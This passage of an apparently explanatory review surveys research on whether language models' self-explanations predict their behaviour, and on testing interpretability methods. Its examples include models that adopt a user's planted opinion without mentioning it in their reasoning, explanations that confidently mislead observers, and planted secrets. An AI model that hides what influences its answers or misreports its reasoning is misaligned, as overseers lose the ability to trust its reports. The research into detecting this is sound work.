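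Explanations helped language models far more than people at the same kind of prediction. They raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15, averaged over three models being explained. The judges could decline to answer, so part of this gain may come from guessing more often when they had explanations. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Model judges are also imperfect substitutes for people, since their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

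In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared explanations from different sources. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before its answer raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, compared with only 3 to 4 points for a justification written afterwards. When Hong and Roth put feature attributions into words, quoting the most influential sentence of the passage added 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word or phrase added almost nothing.

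Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from what it revealed about the passage. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of the model's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so only about a quarter of the gain can reflect something particular to Llama.

### A more positive result

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make binary judgements from short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar case from the same dataset that differed in one or two details. The study used 7,000 of these pairs of cases.

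Since an observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, they divided the uplift by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, a rise from 80% to 86% is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, or 30% of the possible gain. Explanations from every model helped on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. The benefit ranged by subject from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

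Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points; for the Qwen models, it fell from 34.2% to 31.2%. They see the drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The drop is consistent across model families, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have supplied.

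For between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, giving the principle that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was a reasonable justification for the first choice but led to the wrong prediction for the second.

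### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on self-explanations and found that those from two Qwen models gave no uplift before the models had any special training. The studies differ in several ways that could account for this.

| Study | What the observer predicts | Observer | Uplift from self-explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Answer to an altered yes-or-no question | People | 2 points |
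| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Answer to an altered yes-or-no question | Weaker and stronger models | About 30 and 15 points |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Answer to another question about the same passage | GPT-5-mini | 3–4 points for justifications, 18–24 for step-by-step reasoning |
| Mayne and colleagues | Two-way judgement of a similar case | Five models | 4–11 points |
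| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes an unexpected behaviour | Five models | None |

The difference between the tasks probably matters most. Each patient description in the study by Mayne and colleagues contains a few facts, so an explanation that lists the important ones often includes the one that changes. Karvonen and colleagues used long conversations with many possible causes. They also selected surprising behaviour, so a plausible reason was less likely to be correct.

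The baseline also limits how much an explanation can add. When Hong and Roth added facts to a question, the stronger judge scored 62.7% without an explanation, while the weaker judge scored 40.5%, and the stronger judge gained much less from one. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the observer could read the whole conversation and the model's response, which already gave it a good idea of which edits would matter. But its AUC was about 0.81, which left considerable room for improvement, so the high baseline cannot fully explain why the tools failed.

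Weaker observers tend to gain more from explanations, perhaps because an explanation supplies a fact or inference that a stronger observer would have worked out unaided. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the most capable models available as observers, and that stronger ones might get more from an explanation or need it less.

Some researchers doubt that such tests suit self-explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to the many faithfulness tests that alter the input and compare the model's answers. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model less accurate, so a model may behave slightly differently when asked to explain itself than in normal use.

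### Training models to report what influences them

Developers can try to train models to describe their own behaviour more reliably. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for written reasoning that let an observer predict its answer to an altered prompt. In one version, the original prompt contained a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and the altered prompt left it out. In one example, the user gave an opinion on whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut. Before training, a model might follow that opinion without mentioning it. After training, it wrote in its reasoning that it was adjusting its answer to agree with the user.

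The observer's score was the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it detected and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified as uninfluenced. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one set of logic problems, the observer detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with few false alarms. But when the altered prompts were ordinary related questions, training raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on hints did not carry over to ordinary questions and hardly helped with hints that argued against an answer.

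Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the varied claims from their own experiments. After each conversation, the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both improved substantially on new conversations, including simulated safety tests unlike the training material, and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUC. They also improved on planted hints, which had not been part of the training. The larger model still answered "yes" too rarely, recognising only 11% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict.

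When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true, so this success did not depend on introspection. An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but only for planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write full explanations. These helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models made confident claims about the effects of specific edits that were often wrong.

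A model can follow a rule without being able to report it. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate the flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. For half of the coins, the model saw only the flips. It learned to imitate these coins well but could not state their probabilities accurately. The researchers then used 40 of the coins to reward the model for stating probabilities that matched its own flips. Its reports also improved for ten other coins left out of this training.

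They applied the same idea to the category of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B described in two or three sentences how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and training rewarded descriptions that matched its actual responses. A second model, Gemini, then read each description and wrote new requests that Llama would refuse or grant if the description was right. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests it was predicted to refuse. With the trained descriptions, it refused 92% of such requests and still granted 99% of those it was predicted to grant. In a separate test on 400 borderline requests, the normalised gain from its descriptions rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

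These descriptions come closer than most explanations to stating how a model extends a category, because they cover a whole class of requests instead of a single answer. Pres and colleagues did not test them on requests designed to trick the model. Models tended to produce rules such as "be safe", which predict very little because they fit almost any response. To keep the training from rewarding such rules, the researchers used several judges with conflicting ethical views, who would agree about a response only if the rule was specific. The training requests also had to include some that the model refused. Qwen3-8B granted nearly all requests, so a vague description of when it would refuse scored as well as a precise one.

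## What a sound test requires

After training, Llama's descriptions of when it refuses were useful because another model could make predictions from them and check those predictions on new requests. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann et al., 2025) applied the same standard to the inside of networks, using their activations on familiar inputs to predict how they would classify unfamiliar ones.

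### Counting brackets or nesting them

Each network read a string of up to 40 brackets and answered yes or no. Two rules fit the training strings:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

The counting rule and the nesting rule both accept "(())" and reject "(()(". Only the counting rule accepts "())(". Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither, so a network could get a perfect score using either rule. Li and colleagues kept 1,000 strings like "())(" as diagnostic cases.

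They trained 270 small transformers, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the random seed, the order of examples and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All 270 got at least 99% of the familiar strings right, but they disagreed widely on the diagnostic strings. Sixty-six accepted every one, as the counting rule requires, and 28 roughly followed the nesting rule, rejecting at least 90%. Another 18, all with a single layer, accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, where it would have been right only about 75% of the time. A forecast that considered only counting and nesting would have been wrong about these 18 networks.

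An attention head is a part of a transformer that sets how much weight each earlier position gets. Li and colleagues examined each head at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. A violation is a position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from all other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. They could check this without diagnostic cases, because familiar strings such as "()))" also contain violations.

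Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the diagnostic strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the strings had such a head, so lacking one was weaker evidence of how a network would treat the strings than having one.

Li and colleagues then tested forecasts on networks they had set aside. They compared forecasts based on the hierarchical heads with forecasts based on a few general attention statistics, and with a baseline that used only training settings, such as the number of layers. The table gives the AUC for each; random guessing would score 0.5.

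| Basis of the forecast | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unseen settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Training settings alone predicted a network's rule better than its attention did, as long as other networks with the same settings were available for comparison. For example, one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. When the settings were new, this baseline was close to guessing, while attention was still informative. Without the baseline, attention's score of 0.85 would have seemed to show that looking inside a network was the best way to predict its rule.

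### Turning statements into questions

In a second experiment, language models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn either of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules gave the same question for every training sentence, because the first auxiliary was always the main clause's. They give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which becomes "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" by the first rule and "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" by the second.

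Li and colleagues studied 79 models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. In 59 of them, an early head gave more than 20% of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of these 59 models, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on the diagnostic sentences. Of all the models that favoured this rule, 85% had such a head.

These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, favoured the main-clause rule. Finding the head therefore raised the probability that a model favoured this rule only from 67% to 76%. The head is some evidence of which rule a model favours, but much weaker evidence than the 76% alone suggests.

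### Signs and causes

To test whether the heads help to carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks give equal weight to all earlier positions. Networks with heads that had favoured violations in the diagnostic strings then followed the rule less closely, as we would expect if those heads helped to carry it out. Networks with heads that had favoured positions without violations followed the rule more closely after the change, even though such heads were also a sign of the rule. In the question models, flattening the attention of the heads that had predicted the rule made almost no difference.

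Some of these heads seem to be good evidence of the nesting rule even though they work against it, just as antibodies in the blood are good evidence of the infection they fight.

Li and colleagues defend their approach as instrumentalist, meaning that they judge a scientific idea by how well it predicts observations, not by whether it describes what is really there. This standard is reasonable for someone who only has to decide whether to rely on a network. Intervening on familiar inputs would not have helped that person decide any better. Equalising the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who intervened only on those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. The effects on familiar strings were also only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effects on diagnostic strings.

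Knowing the cause still has two advantages. Li and colleagues learned what the heads indicate by studying many similarly trained networks, and the forecasts became less accurate when the training settings changed. A hospital with a single tumour detector has no such collection. Developers who want to change a network's rule also need to know what produces it. Strengthening every hierarchical head to encourage nesting would probably weaken the rule in some networks.

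Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers could predict a property of new models by fitting a curve to past training runs, without understanding what causes it. They regard predictive success as necessary but not sufficient for a scientific understanding of AI. Naomi Saphra co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible. Successful forecasts show that a sign is reliable under the conditions tested, and knowing the cause helps us judge when it will stop being reliable.

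### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Researchers can also study a network's rule from its answers alone by designing diagnostic cases. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues did this for convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

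The researchers showed the images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among those that matched one, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, and it chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore depended heavily on the training pictures.

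The test became a standard way to measure a network's preference for shape or texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three flaws in it:

- The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline.
- The software painted the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the texture more of the picture.
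- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also argue that when two cues conflict, a network may choose the more conspicuous one even if it doesn't depend on that cue in ordinary pictures. So they weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. Large pieces preserve local details such as an ear, while small pieces break these up too. They weakened texture by smoothing the picture and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

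| Observer | Large pieces shuffled | Small pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture, but their own measurements are a reason for caution. With nearly the same settings, by their measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling small pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the network may have coped better with losing texture partly because it lost less of it. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces.

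The two studies describe the network differently, but both results can be right. A network may answer "elephant" for a cat repainted with elephant skin and still recognise a cat whose fur has been smoothed. The earlier test better predicts how the network will treat repainted pictures, and the later one how it will treat blurred pictures. The label "texture-biased" would mislead someone who used it to predict both.

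The training data matter too. Burgert and colleagues found that the same type of network depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images. A useful description of what a network depends on would have to specify its training data and the kinds of change for which the description holds.

### Proofs that cover every input

If a network accepts a limited number of inputs and each has a defined right answer, researchers can sometimes prove how well the network will do on all of them. One example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 positions, 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. There are only 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers, so researchers can check every answer by running the network, but understanding how it finds the answers is harder.

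Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that use a method called the pizza algorithm:

1. The network places each number n on a circle at the angle θn, where θ = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number.
2. It averages the points for the two numbers, a and b. The average lies on the line through the centre at the angle θ(a + b)/2.
3. It doubles that angle to get θ(a + b).
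4. It gives each possible answer c the score |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c)).

The second factor is largest when c is the right answer. The first factor is close to zero when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle, which makes all the scores for that k small. The network adds up the scores for several values of k, so the others can compensate. Researchers had earlier found a clock algorithm, whose scores lack the first factor. Both algorithms can produce the right answer every time.

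Earlier researchers had checked the angle-doubling step by running it on every input, without explaining how the network doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one thin rectangle. They could then calculate a limit on the error from the weights, without trying every pair of numbers.

This standard comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Under this standard, a good explanation of a network should make it possible to prove in fewer steps that the network performs well. The proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so the guaranteed accuracy will be low if the explanation omits something important.

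Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number with the most attention. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The table shows average results for three kinds of proof.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
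| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers and derive the rest | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to group inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy, including on untested inputs. Testing a sample of inputs cannot provide such a guarantee. The third proof is shorter still, but its guarantee is far below the networks' real accuracy because the explanation is not completely faithful. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations tended to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

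The method is hard to apply to larger networks because small unexplained errors accumulate. In one calculation, assuming the worst at every step gave an error limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. The proofs also require an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "a picture of a tumour".

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the approach to a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. Researchers used to work out each proof by hand, but the new method derives one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. The method produces an informative guarantee for some individual parts of the model, but not for the whole model.

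The proof works best when one feature dominates each neuron, so neurons affected by several features are a major source of error. The strongest feature originally accounted for 30% of the features' total effect on a typical neuron. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still rebuilt the activations almost as accurately. The method still cannot produce proofs about the behaviour of large language models.

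### Five requirements

Proof is rarely possible, so most explanation methods need a test on a sample of new cases. The successes and failures of earlier studies suggest five requirements:

1. Researchers settle the method and record its forecasts before they see the model's answers.
2. The test includes diagnostic cases.
3. Researchers compare the forecasts with the best ones they can make without the explanation.
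4. They include random controls, for which a sound method should show no benefit.
5. They test behaviour that arose by itself as well as behaviour that someone planted.

Biderman and colleagues give a classic example of a prediction recorded in advance. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 cm long, and predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it must exist. Others found the moth more than four decades later. An explanation devised after seeing the moth would have been much less impressive.

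Researchers who already know a model's answers can adjust their choice of layer, threshold or wording until the explanation matches those answers. They can also try many methods and report the best. If 20 useless methods each have an independent 5% chance of looking successful, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Lee and colleagues add that a claim about a model must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it to be wrong. "This network uses both shape and texture" fits almost any result, whereas "this network will reject at least 90% of these strings" would be false if the network rejected only 80%.

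Forecasts about diagnostic cases help show whether a method deserves trust on inputs that nobody has thought of. Researchers also need to check the cases for shortcuts. Lee and colleagues describe popular tests in which a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Models often answered correctly after seeing only one of the sentences. Researchers who test explanations can also hide part of the material and see whether the forecasts get worse.

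The right baseline depends on what else is available for predicting the model's answers. In the bracket experiment, the baseline was the list of training settings. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) suggests a stronger one for language models, a second system trained to forecast a model's behaviour from its answers to many inputs, without human-written explanations. These forecasters also worked on a new dataset after brief further training. An explanation method that predicts less accurately than such a system may still help people understand the model, but it is not the best way to predict the model's answers.

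A random control shows whether a method would produce an equally convincing result when there is nothing to explain. Researchers can apply the method to a network with random weights. This test has shown that some heat maps and feature names did not depend on what a network had learned. Researchers can also show the observer an explanation from a different model, as Mayne and colleagues did.

Planted behaviour is useful because researchers know what the right explanation is. But methods that succeed on it may not work on other behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that had exposed planted secrets failed to help with odd behaviour that nobody had planted. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests unplanted behaviour. Each case consists of a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of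 change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. Entrants must predict whether the model will still succeed on the changed versions. The organisers can label each case by running the model on those versions, without knowing how it reaches its answers.

The competition also meets several of the other requirements. Entrants submit finished programs, which the organisers run on 30 hidden problems without an internet connection. In preliminary trials on one model, a probe of the activations was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and both figures have wide margins of error. The rules let entrants use any information about the model, including its output probabilities, so the winning entry may predict well without explaining anything. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*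 page lists the workshop for 11 December 2026.

### A test with one hundred models

Suppose researchers have 100 bracket networks and want to predict which rule each will follow on the diagnostic strings. A baseline that uses only the training settings predicts correctly for 70 of them, and a method that also uses attention patterns predicts correctly for 85. The researchers want to know whether the gain of 15 could be due to chance.

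A common calculation treats the results as two separate samples of 100. The two success rates average 0.775, so if there were no real difference, the gap between them would have a standard error of

√(0.775 × 0.225 × 2/100) = 0.059.

The observed gap of 0.15 is 2.54 times as large. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time.

This calculation is wrong because both sets of forecasts are about the same 100 networks. Some networks are easy enough that both forecasts are right, and others are hard enough that both are wrong. Neither kind helps us decide which method is better. McNemar's test, which Štefánik and colleagues plan to use for their competition, counts only the networks on which exactly one forecast is right.

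Suppose only the method is right about 20 networks and only the baseline is right about 5. If the two were equally good, each of these 25 networks would be equally likely to favour either, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, is

2 × [C(25,20) + C(25,21) + … + C(25,25)] / 2²⁵ = 2 × 68,406 / 33,554,432 = 0.004,

where C(25,20) is the number of ways to choose 20 networks out of 25. The same totals of 70 and 85 could also come from other splits:

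| Both right | Only method right | Only baseline right | Both wrong | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.00006 |
| 65 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0.004 |
| 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0.017 |
| 55 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0.036 |

All four probabilities are below the usual 5% threshold, but the evidence is far stronger in the first row than in the last. For a smaller gain, the split between corrected mistakes and new ones can change the conclusion. If the method were right about 78 networks, the test for separate samples would give a probability of about 0.20, which most researchers would treat as no evidence of a difference. But if the method had corrected eight of the baseline's mistakes without making any new ones, the paired test would give 2 × (½)⁸ = 0.008. Researchers therefore need to publish the result for each network as well as the totals.

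A small probability does not measure how large the gain is. For the split of 20 to 5, the 95% margin of error around the 15-point gain is about 9 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 24 points.

The test also assumes that the networks are independent. Suppose the 100 networks came from ten training settings, with ten random seeds each, and networks with the same settings nearly always followed the same rule. The 20 networks that only the method got right might then come from just two settings, which would be closer to two successes than to 20. The mathematics competition has a similar problem because its roughly 240 test cases come from 30 problems and about eight models. Researchers can reduce this dependence by holding out whole groups, as Li and colleagues did with training settings, and by counting each group as a single result.
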